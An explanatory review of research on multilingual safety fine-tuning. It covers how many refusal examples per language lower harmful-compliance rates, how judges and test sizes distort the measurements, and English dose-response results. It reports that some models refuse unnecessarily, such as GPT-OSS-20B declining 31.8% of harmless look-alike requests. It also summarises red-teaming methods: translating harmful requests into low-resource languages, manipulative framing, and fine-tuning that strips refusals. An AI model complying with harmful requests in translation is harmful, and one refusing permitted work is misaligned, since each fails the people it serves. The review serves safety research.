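# How many safety training examples each language needs before a model's harmful compliance stops falling

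## Refusal training and the gap between languages

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests. They will usually decline to write a script for defrauding pensioners, for example. They learn to do this partly from training examples that pair a harmful request with the reply the developer wants, usually a refusal. Most of these examples are in English, and a few hundred of them bring most of the improvement in that language. The number needed in other languages is less settled. Many models that refuse a request in English will answer it in translation, and a developer who wants to fix this has to decide how many examples to produce for Greek or for Yoruba.

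The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely. It appears in many papers as the attack success rate.

### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. It gets most of its command of each language at this stage, but it is trained only to continue text and has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing them. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with helpful replies. They add safety examples during this stage or soon after, normally mixed with ordinary instructions so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same outline, with pretraining on web text, other datasets and synthetic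 data, followed by post-training to align the model's behaviour with a written statement of values. Anthropic adds that the model's output quality varies by language.

A safety example pairs a request with the reply the model should give. In a mild case, a user asks how to read a flatmate's private messages without the flatmate noticing, and the reply might be, "I can't help with reading someone's messages without their consent. If something is worrying you, I can help you work out how to raise it." In a Swahili safety example, the question is in Swahili, and the reply usually is too. Some training methods also need a reply to avoid, which here would be one that starts explaining how to get past the flatmate's lock screen.

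Developers use these examples in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the given reply. For a request x and a reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …],

where p is the probability the model gives to each token. The loss covers the reply only, so the model learns to produce the refusal and not the harmful question.

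Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of replies to the same request. Write y⁺ for the preferred reply, y⁻ for the one to avoid, and p₀ for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method reacts to a given difference. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the other one. Only the difference counts, so DPO can succeed by making the bad reply rarer without making the refusal itself any likelier. Under both methods an example that the model already handles well has little left to teach it, which is one reason to expect returns to shrink as examples pile up.

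In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used SFT to train several open models on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, then ran DPO on pairs of replies sampled from each fine-tuned model. For Olmo-3-7B, which was already instruction-tuned, the harmful-compliance rate on a multilingual set of harmful requests fell from 21.5% to 4.3% after SFT and to 2.9% after DPO.

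Neither formula has a term for language. A refusal learned from an English pair may or may not carry over to Swahili, depending on how similarly the model handles the two languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) distinguishes two reasons it could fail to carry over. The model might not recognise that a request is harmful because it had little pretraining in the language, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway because it had little safety tuning in that language. Telling these apart requires training runs that vary the amounts of pretraining and safety tuning in the language separately.

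### Languages with much text and languages with little

Researchers sort languages into high-, medium- and low-resource tiers by how much text in each language a model's pretraining data probably contains. The language mix of that data would show this directly, but developers often don't publish it. Of the model families that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, Olmo and Apertus have public training data, while Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, GPT-OSS and Llama-3.3 have only public weights. Papers therefore usually use a language's share of a web crawl instead. A common convention sets the cutoffs at 1% and 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which makes English, Chinese and Spanish high-resource, Korean and Hindi medium-resource, and Yoruba and Zulu low-resource.

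These tiers are rough because a developer may filter the crawl heavily or add books and synthetic text in chosen languages, and because two languages just either side of a cutoff barely differ. The tiers also don't account for how closely languages are related. Galician has little text, but a model trained on a lot of Portuguese and Spanish has already learned most of what it needs for Galician. Finally, the amount of pretraining text in a language doesn't indicate how many safety examples a developer wrote in it.

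Most languages probably have few or no safety training examples. Neuwinger and colleagues describe open safety datasets as heavily English-centric. They say this is because recruiting native speakers who are willing to write harmful prompts is slow and expensive, and because well-aligned language models often refuse to translate such prompts.

Safety research also favors English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, discarding the 28% that did not concern language-model safety. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. English-only papers outnumbered all the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and about half of them never name the language they studied. The survey included only papers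 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so its counts are a proxy, but a tenfold difference allows for considerable error. The survey also examined 24 top-ranking models with published reports and found that 20 had broad multilingual support, but only 5 had reports describing multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful answers).

### The gap in 2026

The widest recent comparison also comes from Neuwinger and colleagues. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and replaced the phrases that made each one harmful with labelled blanks. They translated these templates into 59 languages and filled the blanks in each language, with several fillings per template. They did the same in 44 languages, including English, with 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, which often embed the harmful request in a longer, manipulative framing.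 A judge model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, labelled the replies. The table gives harmful-compliance rates in percent for the original English prompts, followed by the mean over the translated prompts.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
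| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Olmo-3.1-32B shows the familiar gap between English and other languages. It gave unsafe answers to none of the 200 English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones, ranging from 2.4% in French to 25.8% in Albanian. Tested in English alone, it would have ranked among the safest models in the group.

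Qwen3.5-27B has hardly any gap between languages. Its harmful compliance is under 1% in English and on average in translation, and reaches only 1.2% in Zulu, its worst language. It refused 3.5% of harmless look-alike requests on HarmBench, so its low compliance does not come from refusing indiscriminately. GPT-OSS-20B, whose harmful compliance is equally low, refused 31.8% of these harmless requests.

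Llama-3.3-70B shows the opposite pattern, complying with 13.0% of harmful requests in English and an average of 5.3% in translation. Some of that difference comes from the wording of the prompts. When Neuwinger and colleagues put the English requests through the same blank-and-refill procedure as the translations, the English rate dropped to 8.0%, which is still above the translated mean. But that mean includes 0.4% in Dutch and 16.0% in Yoruba, so even this model does worse in some languages than in English. Gemma-4-31B does worse in English on HarmBench but worse in translation on WildGuardMix.

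The English HarmBench column is based on 200 prompts, so each prompt counts for half a percentage point, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Olmo's gap is far too large for this uncertainty to matter, but Qwen's is small enough to be affected, and the difference between 0.5 and 0.4 is too small to interpret. The judge model adds further uncertainty, particularly in languages for which it had little training text. On a subsample of 5,000 replies, two judges from another model family gave main results in the same direction.

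Averages over languages also hide large differences between them. Apertus-v1.5-8B complied with an average of 1.9% of requests across the translated versions of HarmBench, but with 15.5% in Yoruba and 11.1% in Hausa. Yong and colleagues made the same point with Vicuna, an early open model that averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. They recommend reporting the result for the worst language alongside the mean.

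A language's resource tier only loosely predicts how often a model complies with harmful requests. Across several model families and 23 languages, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that refusal of harmful requests falls from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, but the order can differ within a single model. Olmo-3.1-32B complied more often in Greek (24.4%) and Latvian (23.8%) than in Yoruba (16.8%) or Zulu (15.2%), and Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in Korean (11.0%) than in Maltese (2.9%). Similarities between related languages may explain some of this, since Olmo's rates in Galician (4.8%) and Portuguese (4.0%) were close. Poor language ability may also contribute, because a model that writes poor Zulu can fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful enough for a judge to call unsafe.

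There is less public evidence about the large laboratories' closed models, and it mostly concerns languages with plenty of text. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model replied harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these languages is low-resource by the usual cutoffs. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* put different parts of a request into different languages and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests, but the swaps it reports used Spanish and Chinese, which are also high-resource. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human annotators, found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages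 than in English, and that the gap varied with the type of harm.

Models can even be safer in Korean than in English. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested leading general models and Korean models in both languages on 1,235 adversarial tasks about national security and public safety, 496 of them new and 739 from FORTRESS, an earlier English benchmark. Responses in Korean contained less harmful content. When the researchers removed the manipulative framing and made the same requests directly, Korean responses were still slightly less harmful in the closed models but more harmful in the open ones. Some of the apparent caution in Korean therefore came from English-style manipulation working less well in that language.

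### What is left to gain

A language's starting rate is its harmful-compliance rate before a developer adds any safety examples. The evidence indicates that this rate depends on both the model and the language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models with 100 harmful prompts in both English and Somali. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused every English prompt, but in Somali Gemma refused 60% and Llama 7%, with confidence intervals that were far apart. These are older models, and a Somali reply that is not a refusal may be gibberish rather than help, so counting every non-refusal as harmful compliance overstates the rate by an unknown amount. Even so, the results show that neither the language nor a model's English rate is enough to predict its Somali rate.

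A model's starting rate of harmful compliance limits how much further safety examples can reduce it. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned both Olmo-3-7B and Apertus-v1.5-8B on their SFT data. Olmo's rate on the multilingual HarmBench requests fell by 17 points. Apertus began at 2.3% and rose slightly to 3.0% before DPO brought it down to 1.3%. A developer looking only at Apertus might conclude that multilingual safety examples have almost no effect, when its rate was already too low to fall much. Qwen3.5-27B would show even less effect in any of the languages tested.

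The starting point is also unclear, because a released model has already been through its developer's safety training, and developers rarely publish how many examples they used. A model with zero added examples in Yoruba has therefore still been trained on an unknown number of safety examples, most of them probably in English.

In the remaining model-language pairs, such as Llama-3.3-70B in Yoruba or Olmo-3.1-32B in Greek, harmful compliance could still fall. A language with little pretraining text might need more safety examples than English to reach the same low rate, because the model learns less from each one. It might need fewer if training on English examples has already lowered the rate most of the way, so that only a handful in the new language are needed. Or the rate might stop falling at a higher level than in English, however many examples are added, in which case a budget for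 translating refusals would be better spent on something else.

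## How the curve is described and measured

A simple curve keeps these possibilities apart. Let n be the dose, meaning the number of safety examples in a given language, and let p(n) be the harmful-compliance rate after training on them. One shape the curve could take is

p(n) = f + (b − f) · exp(−n/k),

where b is the starting rate, f is the floor (the rate at which more examples bring no further fall) and k sets how slowly the rate falls. This formula is only an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. With k = 200, the first 200 examples close about 63% of the distance between the starting rate and the floor, the next 200 close 63% of what remains, and so on.

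A language that needs more examples than English has a larger k, and one whose rate stops falling at a higher level has a larger f. If examples in other languages have already reduced harmful compliance in the language being measured, b is lower.

### When to call the curve flat

Suppose k is 200 in two languages. Harmful compliance falls from 50% toward a floor of 5% in language A, and from 80% toward a floor of 20% in language B. A researcher wants to report each language's saturation point, the dose beyond which any further fall is too small to matter or to detect.

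Whether language B needs more examples than language A depends on the criterion, even though the two curves stay the same. One criterion is the number of examples that achieves 90% of the possible fall. This depends only on k and is about 461 examples (200 × ln 10) in both languages, so B needs no more than A. A developer may care more about getting harmful compliance below 10%, which takes about 439 examples in A and can't be achieved in B with any number. Someone else might stop once the next 100 examples would lower the rate by less than one percentage point, which happens slightly later in B (about 632 examples) than in A (about 575).

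The comparison also depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate. B's harmful compliance falls more in points (60 versus 45), but A's falls more as a percentage (90% versus 75%).

Most published studies train at only one or two doses, which is often too few to tell a slow fall from a high floor. For example, a hypothetical language C could start at 80%, like B, but have no floor and a k of 383. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate in percent for all three languages.

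| Safety examples | A (floor 5, k = 200) | B (floor 20, k = 200) | C (floor 0, k = 383) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 32 | 56 | 62 |
| 200 | 22 | 42 | 47 |
| 400 | 11 | 28 | 28 |
| 800 | 6 | 21 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 20 | 1 |

At 400 examples, the harmful compliance rate is 28% in both language B and language C. A researcher who tested only that dose could not know that 1,600 examples would nearly eliminate harmful compliance in C but leave it at 20% in B. The formula has three unknowns, so estimating them requires measurements at zero and at least two other doses, one of them well past the point where the curve flattens.

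Even then, the estimated floor depends on the formula. If each doubling of the dose cut the rate by the same proportion, the curve would have no floor, but over a short range of doses it can look much like a curve that has one.

### How many test prompts and training runs

A measured rate also depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. If a model's true harmful-compliance rate is 5%, a test of 100 prompts will find five unsafe answers on average, but two or nine would not be surprising. When two models with rates near p each answer N separate prompts, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of

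√(2p(1 − p)/N).

By the usual 95% standard, a difference between two rates must be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At a 5% rate, that means about 6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.6 with 1,400. A test would still miss a true difference of that size about half the time. A true difference would have to be about 9 points with 100 prompts, or 2.3 with 1,400, for a test to detect it four times out of five.

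This matters a great deal near the floor, where researchers must judge whether the rate is still falling, but hardly at all at the top of the curve, where the first few hundred examples might remove 30 points. In language A, the rate comes within 6 points of its floor at about 400 examples and within 1.6 points at about 670. A researcher who defines saturation as the end of any detectable fall would therefore find it much earlier with the smaller test.

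Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and giving both models the same prompts keeps that variation from skewing the comparison. Suppose one model answers 9 of 100 requests unsafely and another, trained on more examples, answers 3 unsafely, all of which are among the original 9. A standard test that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07. A paired test uses only the six requests where the models differ. The second model answered all six safely, and the p-value falls to 0.03.

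Translating or paraphrasing a request adds less information than writing a new one, because a model that answers one version unsafely is likely to answer others unsafely too. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families of prompts, each made up of an original request, called a seed prompt, and everything derived from it. Their HarmBench track has more than 200,000 prompts, but they all come from 200 seeds. The interval around Apertus-8B's 10.1% on the translated versions ran from 8.4% to 11.9%. With 10,000 unrelated prompts, it would have been about a third as wide. The 1,400 prompts in the calculation above would likewise have to be different requests, not 100 requests with 14 paraphrases each.

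None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can end at different rates because the examples came in a different order or some weights started at different random values. At small doses, the result also depends on which 50 or 100 examples the researcher picked. Suppose the rates from repeated runs at the same dose have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,400 prompts and one run per dose, the smallest reliable difference is then about 5.8 points, not 1.6, and adding prompts barely reduces it. Three runs per dose would reduce it to about 3.6.

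Repeated training runs are expensive, and not every study does them. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained small models three times in each language and averaged the results. Neuwinger and colleagues, who trained larger models on far more data, used one fixed random seed. Their intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of prompts, but not how much they might vary between training runs.

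### Judges in other languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* provides the most useful check on how judge models perform outside English. Human annotators reviewed 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels, 100 in each of six low-resource languages, and agreed with 92.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.787, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.630 in Burmese to 0.925 in Swahili. The annotators worked partly from machine translations of the replies, so they may have missed some errors.

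The judge agreed with the annotators on 92.5% of the 600 replies, but its errors can still badly distort the bottom of a curve. Of the 127 replies the annotators counted as refusals, the judge labelled 13, about 10%, as non-refusals. At that error rate, a model that refused every harmful request would appear to comply with 10% of them. The judge also labelled 32 of the 473 non-refusals as refusals. Together, these errors would make a true fall in compliance from 80% to 5% look like a fall from 77% to 14%.

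Those figures are rough because the audit mixed harmful and harmless requests, and because refusals may be easier to recognise after safety training. But a judge that makes more of these mistakes in Burmese than in English would produce a higher measured floor in Burmese even if the model behaved the same way in both languages.

Changing the judge can make a gap between languages almost disappear. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests was 92.7% in English and 50.5% in Korean. With PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, the rates for the same replies were 97.2% and 95.6%. With Qwen3Guard, they were 93.0% and 57.5%. It is hard to tell which judge is right without a human audit of the Korean replies, though two of the three showed a large gap. PolyGuard does not support Swahili, Burmese, Khmer or Sinhala, so the comparison is not possible in the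 languages where it would be most useful.

The two outside judges supported the direction of Neuwinger and colleagues' main results but agreed less well with the main judge on the level of harmful compliance, with kappas of only 0.40 and 0.46. Agreement was higher in English (0.53 and 0.59) than in low-resource languages (0.31 and 0.42). Most of the disagreement arose because the main judge was stricter and counted partial or dual-use answers as unsafe. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with fewer than half of the main judge's 1,134 unsafe labels. A reported fall of 10 points is still fairly safe evidence of a fall, but a reported floor of 4% is hard to interpret unless the judge is named, and changes of under 2 points did not reliably appear when a different judge was used.

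A common remedy is to translate replies into English before judging them. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in 18 languages, does this because its judge, WildGuard, is less reliable in languages other than English. This replaces the judge's errors with translation errors. Hawkins and colleagues used the same approach and checked 100 back-translations per language. In Hindi, 99% kept the original meaning, as did at least 91% in most other languages, but only 74% did in Irish and Tagalog. They argue that a rough translation is usually enough to show whether a model complied. That seems reasonable for outright refusals but less convincing for replies that hedge or give only part of the answer. A translation system may also turn a garbled reply into readable English.

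Translation can also remove the harmful meaning from a test prompt, in which case the model should answer it. Hawkins and colleagues had native speakers read all 440 of their prompts in each language and rewrite the inaccurate ones. Few studies of low-resource languages have the budget for this.

### Replies that make no sense

How researchers count gibberish and replies in the wrong language can change the measured harmful-compliance rate more than the training does. For example, a model might respond to 100 harmful requests with 30 refusals, 40 harmful answers and 30 replies that make no sense. Its harmful-compliance rate is 70% if researchers count the nonsense as compliance, 40% if they count it as safe, and 57% if they leave it out.

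Published studies differ on how to count garbled or wrong-language replies. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* instructs its judge to count such a reply as a non-refusal unless it clearly refuses. Ifebi and colleagues exclude replies that are very short, contain too many invalid characters or are in neither English nor the language of the request, and count every remaining non-refusal as a successful attack. Their filter removed almost nothing, which they take as evidence that the failures they measured are real. But a fluent-looking but irrelevant Yoruba reply would have passed the filter and counted as a successful attack. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate in Yoruba, measured this way, was 100%.

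Neuwinger and colleagues asked their judge whether each reply was actually unsafe, which tends to count nonsense as safe. They measured a harmful-compliance rate of 15.3% for Llama-3.1-8B in Amharic. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures*, the same model failed to refuse 90.2% of harmful requests in Amharic. The two studies used different requests, which probably explains some of the difference, but a curve with its starting rate from one study and its later points from the other would be worthless.

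Some replies cannot be scored, and Neuwinger and colleagues flag results where this is common, including an Olmo checkpoint with a harmful-compliance rate of 15.4% for which fewer than half of the replies were scorable. They also flag models whose replies often hit the length limit. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful-compliance rate of 4.0% outside English, close to the 3.3% of the version with instruction and safety training. On this test alone, Llama's safety training would appear to have had almost no effect. But more than half of the pretrained model's replies had run to the limit, and on another multilingual set of harmful prompts its rate was 19.8%, against 0.8% for the trained version.

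### Falls that have nothing to do with safety

A model can also stop giving harmful answers because it has become worse at answering anything. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary requests and replies, translated into eight languages, after checking that none of them touched on safety. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on the Hindi version, its harmful compliance in Hindi fell from 42.3% to 4.8%. A developer who saw the same fall after training on 1,000 Hindi refusals would have considered the training a success. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests in English, and the researchers suspect that it was losing its general abilities.

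Longer training made this worse. Their main results come from one epoch (one pass through the training data), but they repeated the experiments with three epochs and, in a few settings, five. Results on English tests changed little between one epoch and three. In the language of the training data, harmful compliance often fell further, particularly for Qwen3-0.6B. After five epochs it frequently reached zero, which they attribute to the collapse of the models' abilities. A researcher who plots harmful compliance against training without checking for this collapse will see a smooth curve that levels off at a very low rate, and could mistake it for successful safety training.

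The number of epochs also affects how to read a dose. Fifty examples shown ten times involve as many training steps as 500 shown once, but give the model far less variety and more opportunity to memorise. If a study adds examples while keeping the number of epochs fixed, it also lengthens training, so some of the fall in harmful compliance may come from the extra steps.

Testing the model on harmless requests in the same language catches much of this. If it stops answering those too, it may be refusing too much or may have lost the ability to answer, and reading a sample of the replies will usually show which. The language has to match because a model can get worse at Irish without getting worse at English.

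Improving a model's command of a language can make the model more harmful. Olmo-3-7B's harmful compliance in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after Neuwinger and colleagues gave it safety training, although its average across all languages fell sharply. The training may have improved the model's poor Amharic faster than it taught the model to refuse. If so, the initial rate of 5.8% did not show that the model was safe in Amharic.

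Ordinary training data can also weaken a model's existing refusals. For Gemma-3-1B, one epoch on the English version of the 1,000 ordinary examples raised harmful compliance in English from 30.2% to 65.5%. Safety examples are normally mixed with such data, so the curve should start from the harmful compliance rate of a model trained on the same mixture without the safety examples. If a developer added refusals to this data and the model ended at 30%, a comparison with the released model would make the refusals look ineffective, even though they had prevented a rise of about 35 points.

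## The English result: a few hundred examples

The belief that a few hundred examples are enough in English comes largely from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues started with three models that had only been pretrained: LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. They fine-tuned each on 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of general requests and replies, then repeated the training with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples added.

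To make the safety examples, the researchers drew 2,000 questions at random from an Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the questions as instructions, so a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. It also wrote a safe reply to each, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the replies by hand.

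Training ran for four epochs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Ordinary instructions made up most of the data however many safety examples were added, so 2,000 safety examples lengthened training by only a tenth. Extra training steps therefore can't account for much of the fall in harm.

The harmful test prompts came in five sets: 100 malicious instructions, 178 requests for hateful text, 40 instructions on controversial topics, 100 requests to justify physically dangerous acts, and 100 harmful questions. Two automatic scorers rated the replies. A small language model that the researchers had trained on human ratings scored harmfulness from 0 to 4. OpenAI's content moderation service scored each of 11 kinds of harm between 0 and 1, and the researchers kept the highest score.

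Both scorers rated responses as less harmful when training included at least 100 safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues judged 500 to 1,000 enough to reduce harm substantially, and the pattern was similar in all three models. General ability changed little. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. With 2,000, however, it also refused many harmless requests that looked harmful.

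These results don't show where harmful compliance stops falling, because they report a mean harmfulness score rather than a compliance rate. LLaMA 7B with 500 safety examples averaged 1.22 out of 4 on the malicious instructions. It could have reached that average by giving very harmful answers to 30% of them or mildly objectionable answers to nearly all. The scorer also tended to rate ordinary helpful replies as harmful, since its training data contained only attempts to provoke harm. Scores from a version retrained with harmless conversations followed the same downward pattern, which supports the direction of the result but still doesn't give a compliance rate.

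The only usable rate is for the model with no safety examples. The researchers read its replies to 50 malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe, a starting rate of 88% (95% interval about 76% to 95%). They also compared its replies by hand with those of the 500- and 2,000-example versions, but recorded which reply was better, not how many were unsafe.

Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They trained no model on more than 2,000 safety examples, and they did not test whether the number needed to bring harm below a given level changes with model size. Their test prompts were direct requests with little variety in phrasing, and they expected skilled attackers to get past the refusals. Models trained to refuse harmful questions were also less reliable at refusing harmful instructions, so even within English the number of examples needed depends on their form.

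### Much smaller and much larger doses

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies to find out how little instruction data a good assistant needs. Safety was a side issue, and only 13 of the examples addressed it. Their replies refused all or part of a toxic or malicious request and explained why.

The resulting model replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. With so few malicious prompts, the true harmful-compliance rate on such requests could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without the 13 examples, so we don't know how much the examples contributed. The model sometimes refused outright, for instance when someone asked for a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was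 implicit.

Meta tested much larger amounts of safety data while building Llama 2-Chat in 2023. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or all of about 100,000 safety examples, so the smallest amount above zero was about 1,000. As the amount of safety data increased, scores from Meta's own safety reward model (a model trained to rate replies) rose, and the worst replies gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed about the same.

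Meta's tests, which showed a benefit from tens of thousands of examples, were more demanding than those on which a few hundred were enough. They included prompts that people had written to manipulate the model, and much of the later gain was in the rare, very bad replies. Meta's experience with written examples of safe replies was closer to Bianchi and colleagues' result. It found that the model had generalised from only a few thousand of them, and then switched to training on human preferences.

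The two experiments also diluted their safety examples to different degrees. A thousand examples made up about 5% of Bianchi and colleagues' training data but only about 0.1% of Meta's. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) tested the effect of dilution directly. With the number of safety examples held at 4,000, the safety gain shrank as the general data grew from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. The familiar figure of 500 to 1,000 safety examples comes from a mixture with 20,000 ordinary instructions, so a developer with a million ordinary instructions can't assume it will hold.

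### Few repetitions on newer models

Researchers have rarely repeated these experiments with varying numbers of safety examples on newer models. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) comes closest, and it reports actual rates of unsafe replies. It used LLaMA3.1-Alpaca, which, judging by its name, is a Llama 3.1 model tuned on Alpaca instructions. The training set for these experiments contained only safety data.

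| Safety examples | Unsafe replies (%) |
|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75 |
| 800 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 1,200 | 0.85 |
| 1,400 | 0.80 |
| 1,600 | 0.70 |
| 1,800 | 0.70 |

The researchers concluded that the model had essentially converged by 1,000 examples. Every rate is a multiple of 0.05%, which would fit a validation set of 2,000 prompts. If the set is that size, unsafe replies fell from 55 to 20 as the number of examples rose from 600 to 1,000, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. They then fell from 20 to 14 as the number rose to 1,800, a drop that chance could easily produce.

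The rate levels off near 1,000 examples, which agrees with the upper end of Bianchi and colleagues' range. But the series starts at 600, where the rate is already below 3%, so it misses the steep part of the curve. A developer can't tell from these data whether 100 or 300 examples would have done nearly as well.

Most other recent work picks a number of safety examples without testing others. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) cites Bianchi and colleagues and puts 200 safety examples into a training set of 2,000. *STAR-1* (2025) uses 1,000 examples to make reasoning models safer, and its comparisons show that the effect of the same number of examples can depend heavily on their quality. One model's average safety score was 76.0 after training on 1,000 examples of middling quality and 90.3 after training on 1,000 of high quality. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varies the number from 256 to 2,048,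 but does so to check that its ranking of reply styles by false refusals holds at every size.

Among these papers, *SAFEPATH* (2025) reports the smallest effective number of examples. Eight made a reasoning model substantially safer, and using the whole safety set, ten times as large, made little further difference. However, the method trains on a special set of safety triggers, so eight of its examples may not be comparable to eight ordinary refusals.

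### Teaching refusal and restoring it

Far fewer examples, sometimes only one, were enough in experiments on models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and then lost that behavior in further fine-tuning.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained several chat models to stop refusing, using 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each model for ten epochs on one safety example, a question about bypassing system security checks paired with a two-sentence refusal. The table gives harmful-compliance rates in percent on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful prompts.

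| Model | As released | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |

The repair made the models safer without making them refuse everything. In a parallel test, Llama learned to write database queries from data that also contained the 100 harmful examples. It scored 97.3 on that task before the repair and 97.1 after. Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and began to lower the task score.

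Each model went back to roughly its own earlier rate. Mistral still answered 16.4% of the harmful requests, close to the 23.6% it had answered as released, while Llama again answered almost none. The single example seems to have restored whatever refusal behaviour the original developer had built into each model. LLaMA 7B in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment had no such behaviour to restore, so the single-example result does not conflict with theirs, nor does it mean that one refusal could have replaced their 500.

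Restoring refusals after harmless fine-tuning takes similar numbers of safety examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by training them on ordinary Alpaca examples. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

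Extra safety examples can make a model harder to break even after its harmful-compliance rate has stopped falling. Guo and colleagues gave some models 256 additional safety examples and others about 10,000. Both versions complied with none of the harmful test requests, so by that measure the examples beyond 256 made no difference. After further training on 100 ordinary examples, the Llama version with 256 complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests and the version with 10,000 complied with 59.6%. For Qwen the difference was smaller, 72.4% against 67.5%, and these are averages of only two runs.

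*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports the same tendency in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the share of safety examples rose, the models became somewhat safer straight after training, but their safety after later fine-tuning improved faster. A developer whose customers will fine-tune the model might therefore want many more examples than the ordinary curve suggests, although even 10,000 gave poor protection here.

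### Why so few might be enough

Zhou and colleagues proposed an explanation, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, in which a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Applied to refusals, this would mean that a pretrained model can already tell a request for a bomb recipe from one for a cake recipe. The safety examples only have to teach it to refuse harmful requests, which takes far less data than teaching it what is harmful.

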